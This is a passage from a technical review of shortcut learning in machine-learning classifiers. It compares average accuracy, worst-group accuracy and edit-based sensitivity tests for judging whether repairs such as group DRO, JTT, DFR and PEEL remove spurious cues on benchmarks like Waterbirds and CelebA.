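| | Jo and colleagues, 2025 | 94.9 / 47.7 | 92.6 / 89.3 | 88.1 / 81.5 | 90.6 / 80.7 |
| | Park and colleagues, 2025 | 95.1 / 62.6 | 91.4 / 89.0 | – | – |
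| | Garg and colleagues, 2026 | 95.7 / 40.3 | 92.8 / 89.3 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.1 / 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 | – | – |
| | *Just Train Twice*, 2021 | 82.4 / 67.9 | – | 78.6 / 72.6 | – |
| | Park and colleagues, 2025 | 80.9 / 66.8 | 81.1 / 76.0 | – | – |
| CivilComments | *Just Train Twice*, 2021 | 92.6 / 57.4 | 88.9 / 69.9 | 91.1 / 69.3 | – |
| | Park and colleagues, 2025 | 85.4 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 70.6 | – | – |

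The table contains fewer independent experiments than it appears to. Park and colleagues took their scores for standard training and group DRO from an earlier benchmark study, and Garg and colleagues took all their Waterbirds and CelebA comparison scores from earlier papers. The two JTT results in the Garg rows repeat the 2021 results.

Most often, average accuracy fell and worst-group accuracy rose. On CelebA, group DRO lowered the average by 2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 41. Some loss is expected when a shortcut carries information that the core features lack, but the size of the drop doesn't reliably show how much of the shortcut a method removed. JTT lowered the CelebA average by 7.6 points and raised worst-group accuracy by only 34. Since group DRO achieved a larger gain with a smaller loss on the same data, most of JTT's loss can't be an unavoidable result of ignoring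 the gender shortcut.

The drop in average accuracy also depends on how strongly a method favors the worst group. On Waterbirds, standard training with default settings scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights scored 96.6% and 84.6%. When Sagawa and colleagues added an adjustment that gives small groups more emphasis, worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, but the average fell to 93.7%. The adjustment lowered average accuracy by almost 3 points for a 6-point gain on the worst group, after the earlier 25-point gain had lowered it by less than a point.

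The average can also fall without any gain in worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often on MultiNLI, average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%. This sampling overemphasised a rare group, yet the model's training accuracy on that group was still very low.

**The average stays flat while the worst group improves.** In the clearest example, Jo and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 28 points while the average fell by 0.3, less than the standard deviation of 1.0 for standard training. Group DRO reached about the same worst-group accuracy in their table, with an average more than 4 points lower. It shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss, so it may lose accuracy on landbirds on land, which account for about 73% of the average.

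DFR does not always keep average accuracy flat. On CelebA, its average fell by more than 4 points. On MultiNLI, group DRO's average was roughly flat in the table by Park and colleagues, where it rose by 0.2 points, but the original experiment found a small loss of 1.4 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 11 points in both.

**Sometimes average and worst-group accuracy both barely change.** With default regularisation, group DRO moved the MultiNLI average from 82.5% to 82.0% and worst-group accuracy from 65.7% to 66.4%, much like its failure on CelebA. Liu and colleagues report a similar result for DFR on a harder version of Waterbirds, whose training data contain no birds on mismatched backgrounds. DFR's average was 76.4%, against 74.8% for standard training, and its worst-group accuracy was 48.2%, against 46.4%. The standard deviations for standard training were 3.0 and 6.9 points,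 so neither difference means much. DFR works by balancing groups, so it can do little when two of the four are missing.

A developer can also make an intervention fail by choosing its settings for average accuracy. JTT settings chosen for the best average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while settings chosen for worst-group accuracy gave 86.7% and 81.1%. The first two figures are lower than those for standard training in the same paper, although the standard models' settings were chosen for worst-group accuracy. JTT with an extra weight of 1 is identical to standard training, so a search for the best average can lead back towards no intervention.

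Liu and colleagues trained and tested a standard model on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. Group DRO, JTT and DFR all scored higher on the ordinary images, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Class imbalance could also explain the higher scores. Only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds, with or without the backgrounds, and a standard model is biased against the rarer class. The three methods also correct some of that imbalance, so they could beat the background-free model without overfitting.

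### Average accuracy has more than one meaning

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowers average accuracy in three tables and raises it in two. Most of this disagreement probably comes from how the papers calculate the average.

Like Alavi, Sagawa et al. and Jo et al. compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. The alternative, counting correct answers over the whole test set, does not give in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, because Sagawa et al. rebalanced the test set to include enough birds on the wrong background to measure accuracy on them.

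The choice of weighting changes the average by about 11 points. The standard model in *Just Train Twice* was right on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. These figures average 97.3% when weighted by training shares, as the paper reports, and about 86% on the rebalanced test set. The 84.1% that Park and colleagues list for standard training is close to 86%, and a training-weighted average that low would be hard to explain. The 90.7% from Liu and colleagues also looks like a plain average over the test set.

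Alavi's results for PEEL, which randomly swaps backgrounds, show how the choice changes the reading. Each row below uses the same predictions and differs only in the weights on the four groups. The middle row assumes that waterbirds are as common in the test set as in training.

| Average | Standard training | PEEL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by training shares | 98.0% | 97.9% | −0.1 |
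| Plain average over the rebalanced test set | About 91% | About 98% | About +7 |
| Simple mean of the four groups | 88.9% | 96.6% | +7.7 |

PEEL did not change accuracy on the training-weighted average, but it fixed most of the model's errors on the rebalanced one. An unchanged training-weighted average is therefore compatible with complete success. A successful repair should usually raise the rebalanced average by several points, so a flat result there is a warning that the repair may have failed. A reader who doesn't know which average a paper uses can often tell from the untreated model's score. In the table above, standard training on Waterbirds scores about 97% on the training-weighted average and roughly 84–91% on the rebalanced one.

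This matters less for CelebA and MultiNLI, whose test sets have roughly the same mix of groups as their training sets. But averages from different papers may not be comparable for other reasons, such as labelling errors. Jo and colleagues point out that Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO's average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7% and its worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. Labelling errors may therefore explain part of the apparent drop in average accuracy under group DRO.

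### Equal averages, different models

In the CelebA results for standard training, average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Across the table and the other training settings that Sagawa and colleagues tried, average accuracy ranges only from 94.6% to 95.8%, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 25.0% to 62.6%. The model with the highest average had a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%, lower than several models with lower averages. Some of this spread is sampling error, because the rarest group is small, but that seems unlikely to explain a range of more than 37 points.

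D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviours or conditions that held-out data rarely covers. These included corrupted photographs for image classifiers, retinal images from an unfamiliar type of camera for a medical model, and sentences about gender and occupation for language models. Models with nearly identical held-out accuracy often differed much more on the stress tests.

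An unchanged average after a repair doesn't show that the model still works the same way. If its stress-test results change, the repair may not be the cause, because retraining with another seed might have changed them too. The obvious remedy is to compare several treated models with several untreated ones, but this is expensive for large models.

Repaired models have the same weakness. Jo and colleagues built a version of CelebA in which blond men never wear glasses in the training data and always wear them in the test data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original and 59.8% on this version, while its average was 92.6% and 92.4%. DFR's worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on the original and 50.3% on this version, and its average was again almost the same. The average did not reveal the problem, and neither did worst-group accuracy on the original test set, because the blond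 men there included men without glasses.

### When accuracy on shifted data follows the headline score

Other evidence suggests that headline scores are more informative than this. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. On many datasets, the two rose together, and the models lay close to a straight line when plotted on rescaled axes. This held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. The relation was weaker in some cases, including certain artificial image corruptions and a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals.

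In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark probably does not test reliance on shortcuts if in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data rise together. A proper test needs a shift that makes the shortcut misleading enough to hurt the models that use it. Relying on the shortcut then raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers accuracy on the shifted data, so the two should not be strongly and positively correlated. Many popular benchmarks do show a strong positive correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues consider them unsuitable for judging whether removing shortcuts is worthwhile. They do not take the correlation as evidence that developers can largely rely on in-distribution accuracy and stop worrying about shortcuts.

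In the earlier example, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, so a model that follows the shortcut scores higher in-distribution. Suppose the shortcut is still right 92% of the time on the shifted data. The shortcut-following model then wins again, 92% to 90%, and removing the shortcut looks like a mistake on both tests. If the shortcut is right only half the time, that model drops to 50%, while a model that follows the core feature stays at 90%. The order reverses only when the shortcut becomes less reliable than the core feature, so a test with a real but mild shift can still favour the behaviour a developer wants to remove.

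Miller and colleagues describe how accuracies move together on many existing datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues don't contradict those facts, but they dispute what the datasets can show. Their argument seems right for the narrower question of whether a model uses a shortcut. Miller and colleagues' finding is still useful, because a developer who expects only the kinds of shift they studied may reasonably care more about overall accuracy.

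The correlation also depends on which models are included. Sagawa and colleagues trained three standard models on Waterbirds with different regularisation, which had average accuracies of 93.8%, 95.7% and 97.3% and worst-group accuracies of 6.7%, 21.3% and 60.0%, respectively. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but someone who saw only these might conclude that a better average means less reliance on the background. Two group DRO models trained with the same regularisation as the first two do not fit this pattern, with averages of 93.2% and 96.6% and worst-group accuracies of 86.0% and 84.6%. It therefore makes sense to test whether a shifted benchmark can detect a shortcut by including at least one model already known not to depend on that shortcut. If that model also lies on the line, an unchanged score on the shifted benchmark adds little information beyond an unchanged headline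 score.

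## What does worst-group accuracy settle, and where does it mislead?

Since the average can hide a successful repair, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy beside it. An evaluator sorts the test items into groups, typically one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and takes the lowest accuracy among them. If group g has n(g) test items and the model gets c(g) of them right, then

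worst-group accuracy = the minimum over all groups of c(g) / n(g).

Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data, so even a large gain in a very small group barely changes the average. If that group has the lowest accuracy, worst-group accuracy rises by the full gain, unless another group becomes the worst.

Worst-group accuracy works well when researchers plant the shortcut themselves, because they then know the right groups. *HullProbe* (2026), a study of ship classifiers, planted three colour shortcuts and measured how often recolouring the hull changed a correct prediction. Across 35 combinations of training method and shortcut, that rate had a correlation of −0.97 with worst-group accuracy. On natural data, the shortcut may be unknown, and the groups may be tiny, mislabelled or badly chosen.

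### Noise in small groups

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a group of 180 items at 50% accuracy, this is about 3.7 points, so the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way.

Taking the minimum also biases the result downwards. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of four groups, and each group has 180 test items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the lowest of the four will average about 77%. With 16 such groups, it will average about 75%. The bias almost disappears when one group is far worse than the others, because that group then comes last nearly every time. A repair that makes the groups equally accurate will therefore look a few points less successful than it was.

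Model selection also introduces luck. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the winner's validation score is partly due to chance. This is hard to avoid, because selecting on average accuracy instead can reduce worst-group accuracy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Selecting on average validation accuracy lowered test worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Even when models were selected on worst-group accuracy, JTT's result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs.

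### Two validation images per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs under much harsher conditions, with almost no examples in the minority groups. They used five image collections:

| Collection | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
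| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender cut each of the first four datasets down to 800 training and 200 validation images, in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label for 98% of the images in both classes, which leaves two small minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly on the shortcut and the other is split 98 to 2, which leaves one small minority group. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The test sets were much larger, although the smallest group in CelebA Blond had only 165 test images. They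 used the fifth dataset, Follicles, unchanged, with its 1,507 images.

A separate network was trained from scratch, with standard training, on each of the nine datasets. The network trained on symmetric Squares scored 97.5% on the validation images but 1.8% on the worst test group. Its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 100% because it had memorised the few exceptions, so worst-group accuracy is useful only on held-out items.

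They then applied five corrections to the same starting networks. Two were DFR and group DRO, which here fine-tuned the trained network instead of training a new one. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and projects it out. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates edited images that change the network's answer. A teacher, here a network trained on balanced data, picks out the edited images whose true class has not changed, and these images go into the training set with their original labels.

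Each cell below gives the simple mean of the four group accuracies, then worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. DFR, group DRO and the two ClArC methods had the true group labels, while CFKD doesn't need group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
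| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
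| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

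CFKD had the best group mean on six of the nine datasets. The group mean and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, but RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points on asymmetric Camelyon17 while the group mean stayed flat. On symmetric Smiling, group DRO raised the mean by 5 points while worst-group accuracy fell slightly.

In several cases the correction did almost nothing. DFR barely changed either number on symmetric Squares, asymmetric Smiling or the two versions of Blond. Its drop from 38.2% to 35.8% on symmetric Blond amounts to four photographs out of 165. Delzer and Bender found a likely reason. The starting network usually classified all 32 of DFR's fine-tuning images correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. DFR's developers recommend fine-tuning on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender decided against this because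 the other methods had no extra data. These results are therefore weak evidence of how DFR performs when used as its developers intended. Delzer and Bender could not explain CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the generated tissue images looked plausible.

The validation sets also caused problems. A group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time on each of two such minority groups will classify all four validation images correctly one time in 16. If the networks' errors were independent, a search over 20 of them would find at least one perfect score about 72% of the time. A network that is right 90% of the time would still misclassify at least one of the four images about a third of the time. Delzer and Bender selected on the group mean, which depends on the same few images. On asymmetric Blond, this led them to apply P-ClArC's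 projection at the first layer, although the sixth gave the best test result.

Some of the test results are also shaky. Four methods tie at exactly 66.7% on Follicles, and DFR's 70.8% is what one more correct image would give in a group of 24. Each dataset has only one starting network, so the table cannot show how much the results would vary between runs.

### Raising the number while the shortcut stays

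Moving a classifier's decision threshold can by itself raise its worst-group accuracy by many points. For example, suppose a hair-colour classifier adds 2 to a score for blond hair, subtracts 2 for other hair, subtracts a further 2.5 for men, and answers "blond" if the total is above 0. A blond man gets −0.5, so the classifier is wrong about every blond man. A woman who isn't blond gets −2, so lowering the threshold to −1 makes the classifier right about all four groups, even though being male still lowers the score by 2.5.

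*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) multiplies each class's score in a trained network by a constant chosen on a validation set with group labels. Without any retraining, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 82.8%, though average accuracy fell somewhat. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by only 5 points, from 76.3% to 81.6%. Group DRO's lead over standard training on CelebA was 54 points before the adjustment and 7 points after both models were adjusted. Much of the apparent improvement on CelebA may therefore come from a better threshold for a rare class.

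Balancing the classes during training can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the shortcut just as predictive. When Idrissi and colleagues sampled every class equally often, worst-group accuracy averaged 76.2% over the four benchmarks, against 73.5% for standard training and 74.1% for JTT. In CelebA's training data, the odds of being blond are about 15 times higher for women than for men. Balancing the classes multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Balancing the groups removes the correlation, and it did somewhat better, averaging 78.8% when they discarded data until all groups were equally large. Group DRO reached 80.5%, and most of its lead came from MultiNLI.

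Idrissi and colleagues' untreated baseline, a model given standard training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported with default settings. Idrissi and colleagues had tried up to 50 combinations of settings and chosen both the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. Stronger regularisation may have reduced those models' use of the shortcut, but this can't be determined from the score alone. A developer who tunes the treated model this way but leaves the baseline at its defaults may credit the treatment with the effect of the tuning.

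Worst-group accuracy can also depend on how a developer balances the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) sampled the rare class more often or gave it more weight. Over long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy eventually fell to no better than without balancing, probably because the networks overfitted the rarest group. Discarding examples of the common class helped on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, where it cut the number of images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

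Wrong labels distort accuracy most in small groups. If a dataset labels a landbird as a waterbird and shows it on land, the image counts towards the rarest group, and a model that identifies the bird correctly is marked wrong. Jo and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested group DRO on a version of Waterbirds with different species in the rarest group at test time. Group DRO scored 91.7% on that version, slightly higher than on the original, as though the unfamiliar birds were easier to classify. After they corrected the original's labels, group DRO scored higher on the original.

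### When the number stays low without the shortcut

If a network never learned the core feature, removing the shortcut leaves it guessing, so in a two-class task it would score about 50% in every group. Jo and colleagues list 47.7% for standard training on CelebA's worst group, so worst-group accuracy would barely change. Average accuracy is more useful here because it would fall from about 95% to 50%.

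A group's score can also be low for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that weak classifiers, such as one for dog breeds, often err because they have underfitted the data or confuse similar classes. A measure that equates low group scores with shortcut use would misclassify these errors. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied AI agents that learned to call a search tool whenever an irrelevant marker appeared. It measures reliance on the marker as the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss, but the same gap would appear if one group of questions were harder.

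Sometimes the repair helps the original worst group, and another group becomes the worst. This happened when Delzer and Bender applied DFR to asymmetric Squares using group labels inferred by clustering. One of the majority groups became the weakest, so worst-group accuracy would not have reflected any further gain for the minority group. Reporting every group's accuracy avoids this problem with no extra work. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this in part, reporting worst-group accuracy alongside accuracy on images whose shortcut agrees with the label, to check that a correction does not spoil answers that were already right.

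Worst-group accuracy misleads most seriously when nobody has defined the relevant group. Delzer and Bender inferred group labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. Stopping the network from using the bar could leave worst-group accuracy by hospital unchanged, and correcting the colour cast could raise it even if the network still used the bar. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and in one of those only 20% of the images it assigned to a minority group belonged there.

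Even for a known shortcut, the score depends on how the groups are defined. LaBonte and colleagues point out that some papers give each identity in CivilComments its own groups, while others combine all the identities into one attribute, which gives four groups. The same model can therefore have two different worst-group accuracies on the same comments.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

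Methods that have high worst-group accuracy on one benchmark often do poorly on others, so a high score on one is weak evidence that a method removes shortcuts in general. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with results on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. For example, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

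They suspected that the benchmarks measure different things, and devised a statistic to test this:

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | standard model)].

The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on small groups. A high K means discouraging the shortcut makes the worst group much easier to predict, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Low worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and NICO++ probably has other causes, and a method that does well there may not be removing a shortcut.

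Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should produce unequal group accuracies under standard training, give different methods different scores, and agree most with benchmarks that have a similar K. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Its group accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, so it had no real worst group. MultiNLI failed the third requirement, agreement with similar benchmarks. Idrissi and colleagues had earlier noticed that negation words help with only a small share of MultiNLI's sentence pairs, which fits its low K.

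For a developer choosing a repair, they recommend the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This was the best of three selection strategies on five of eight datasets, but it beat the method with the highest overall average by at most about two points. K also requires group labels, so the strategy can't be used for a shortcut that nobody has identified. Delzer and Bender's later results also show that rankings change between datasets. Of the five corrections, DFR had the lowest group mean on both versions of Squares but the highest on asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD, which usually did best, produced no improvement.

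### Reading the average and the worst group together

If worst-group accuracy rises by more than sampling error can explain while the average stays flat, the developer can say that the model makes fewer mistakes on the group that used to be worst. To judge whether the model has stopped using the shortcut, the developer also needs to check which other groups improved. In a two-class task, moving the threshold towards one label can help only the groups with that label and may hurt the others, so if the mismatched groups of both labels improve, the threshold can't be the whole explanation. PEEL's result on Waterbirds passes this check, since both kinds of bird improved on mismatched backgrounds. Rescaling the untreated model's class scores before comparing it with the treated one, as Seo and Han did, also makes the comparison fairer. A gain that remains after both checks is good evidence about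 that shortcut, but not about shortcuts that the groups don't cover.

When average and worst-group accuracy both stay flat, the result is harder to interpret, and much depends on how far worst-group accuracy could have risen. On CelebA, it is often below 50% after standard training and between 80% and 90% after a successful repair. A group of 180 images is easily large enough to reveal a gain of that size. If perhaps 5% of successful interventions and 90% of failed ones would leave worst-group accuracy flat, a developer who began with a 50% chance of success should now put it at about 5%. This assumes that the network had learned to recognise hair colour and that gender was the shortcut. If the worst group was already close to the average, or the groups are based on the wrong attribute, a successful intervention would probably leave both numbers flat too, and worst-group accuracy would add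 almost no information to the average.

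## How can one tell whether the model still uses the shortcut?

Worst-group accuracy counts mistakes, and a model can make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A more direct test changes the shortcut in an input, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If f(x) is the prediction for an input x, and x′ is the same input with only the shortcut altered, then

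shortcut sensitivity = the share of test inputs for which f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The calculation doesn't need the correct labels. Alavi's count of bird predictions that change with the background is a measurement of this kind.

### A marker in the corner

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, ran this test before and after a repair. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint 4 × 4-pixel marker in the corner of every automobile picture. Adding the marker to 9,000 test pictures of other things changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% before it had seen the marker in training. The realistic target for a repair is therefore about 1.2%, because altering the pictures changes a few borderline answers even in a network that has never learned the shortcut.

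The repair used a small number of counterexamples. About half were correctly labeled pictures of things other than automobiles, with the marker, and the rest were pictures of automobiles without it. A matched control used the same pictures and labels but left out the marker, and another used random pictures. The table shows how many percentage points sensitivity fell from 33.5%.

| Pictures added | Marked counterexamples | Same pictures, no marker | Random pictures |
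|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

With 50 pictures, the counterexamples lowered sensitivity by 23.4 points, to about 10.1%. The matched control, which used the same pictures without the marker, lowered it by 8.7 points, probably because every update also replayed thousands of other training pictures. Without that control, a developer would attribute the whole fall to the counterexamples, and could see sensitivity drop by a quarter even after a repair that contained no marked counterexamples.

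The repair was also incomplete. The marker still changed the network's answer 10.1% of the time, about eight times as often as in the clean network, and the rate was still near 6% even with 200 pictures. Meanwhile, accuracy on automobiles had risen from 48.3% to 80.5% with 50 pictures. Automobiles are one of ten equally common classes, so this gain alone would raise average accuracy by only about three percentage points.

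### Edits that change more than the shortcut

A changed prediction is good evidence of shortcut use only if the edit leaves the core feature intact. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark could have caused some of that loss by obscuring the objects. But accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which is hard to explain unless the network had learned to associate the watermark with cartons.

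Li and colleagues also tested a network trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Its ordinary score was the same as the standard network's, 76.1%, but it lost 18.6 points under the watermark, compared with 26.7 for the standard network. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 38 points, almost as much as the standard network's. Mixup seems to have made the other classes less vulnerable to the watermark but done little to weaken the carton shortcut, and the ordinary score shows neither result.

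Recording which answer the model switches to helps show whether it still uses the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that should follow a verbal instruction but may instead follow a visual cue that accompanied the task in training. The paper pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task. A plain failure rate would also include robots that attempted the right task but dropped something.

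In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to detectors of fake speech. The silences in their training recordings differ between real and fake speech, so a detector can learn from the silences instead of the voice. They argue that changing the silences is a clean test because it leaves the voice alone, while filtering out a band of frequencies may also remove real traces of synthesis. Adding four seconds of silence or noise to fake recordings raised one detector's error cost by 44 to 66 times its original value of 0.004. Even this edit may not be entirely clean, because the detector takes inputs of about four seconds. If it crops recordings after the padding is added, silence at the start would push out most of the speech.

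If a clean edit is impossible, an evaluator can look for real examples where the shortcut and the label disagree. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every training image of an enlarged heart came from one camera position and every normal image from the other. The classifier scored 98.2% on test images with the same pairing as the training images and 39.6% on 53 images with the opposite pairing. However, the two test sets show different patients, so they may differ in more than camera position.

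*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares training methods that specify which parts of an image a model should use, and finds that reliance on a shortcut was easiest to reduce when the shortcut could be separated from the foreground. Such shortcuts are also the easiest to edit, so direct tests may make repairs look more effective than they generally are.

### When no prediction flips

A model can use a shortcut heavily even when no single edit changes its answer. Alavi added four more artificial cues to the cat-and-dog images, for a total of eight, and tested each by randomising it and counting how many predictions changed. In three of five runs, this flip test detected none of the eight cues.

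A model can depend almost entirely on the cues and still give the same answer when one of them is reversed. In the weighted vote from the earlier examples, suppose the animal alone indicates the correct label 73% of the time, which gives it a weight of about 1, and each of eight independent cues does so 95% of the time, which gives each a weight of 2.94. When the animal and all the cues indicate the correct label, the total is 24.5. Reversing one cue lowers the total by twice its weight, to 18.7, and the answer stays the same. If four cues are reversed, they cancel the other four, and the answer depends on the animal alone. Under these assumptions, reversing a single cue changes the answer on only about one image in 1,000.

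Alavi's alternative test measures how much the margin between the two labels changes. In the example, reversing any cue moves the margin by 5.9, whether or not the answer changes. The test detected all eight cues. PEEL used the test to choose which cues to randomise, and the resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%, about the same as when Alavi specified all eight cues in advance.

A flip test can miss a model's reliance on shortcuts when there are two or more. If the core has a weight of 4 and each of two shortcuts has a weight of 3, the model stays right when either shortcut is reversed but is always wrong when both are. Testing combinations would reveal this, but eight shortcuts have 255 combinations. The margin test avoids that search, but it can also flag shortcuts too weak to cause an error. If the core had a weight of 7, the model would be right on every combination, yet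 reversing either shortcut would still change the margin. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model will fail should therefore reverse the flagged shortcuts together after a positive margin test.

### Placebo edits

Almost any edit moves the margin a little, so the test needs a baseline. Alavi found that the choice of baseline matters a lot. One version of PEEL looks for possible shortcuts by comparing images that are difficult for the model with images it classifies confidently. It then edits the suspected shortcut and checks whether the margin moves more than it does under harmless changes such as mirroring, cropping or slightly altering the colours.

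With this baseline, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits as real shortcuts. A placebo edit performs the same operation without changing the suspected shortcut, for example by replacing one land background with another. The test also flagged 9 of 28 shortcuts that training had already removed, so about a third of those repairs would have looked like failures. The selection of images seems to cause these errors. The difficult images have unusually small margins and the confident ones unusually large margins, and any large edit tends to shift these margins, whether or not it changes the shortcut.

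When Alavi used placebo edits as the baseline, both false-alarm counts fell to zero and every confirmation from the first round of testing remained. Alavi made this change after discovering the problem, so the new baseline still needs a fresh trial. Thirty placebos are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

A shortcut test should compare edits of about the same size and kind. To test whether a model relies on land or water backgrounds, an evaluator would measure how often replacing a land background with water changes the prediction, then subtract how often replacing it with another land background does. If a repair reduces both rates by the same amount, the model has become less sensitive to new backgrounds in general, but the difference between land and water may affect its predictions as much as before.

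### Removing one shortcut can expose another

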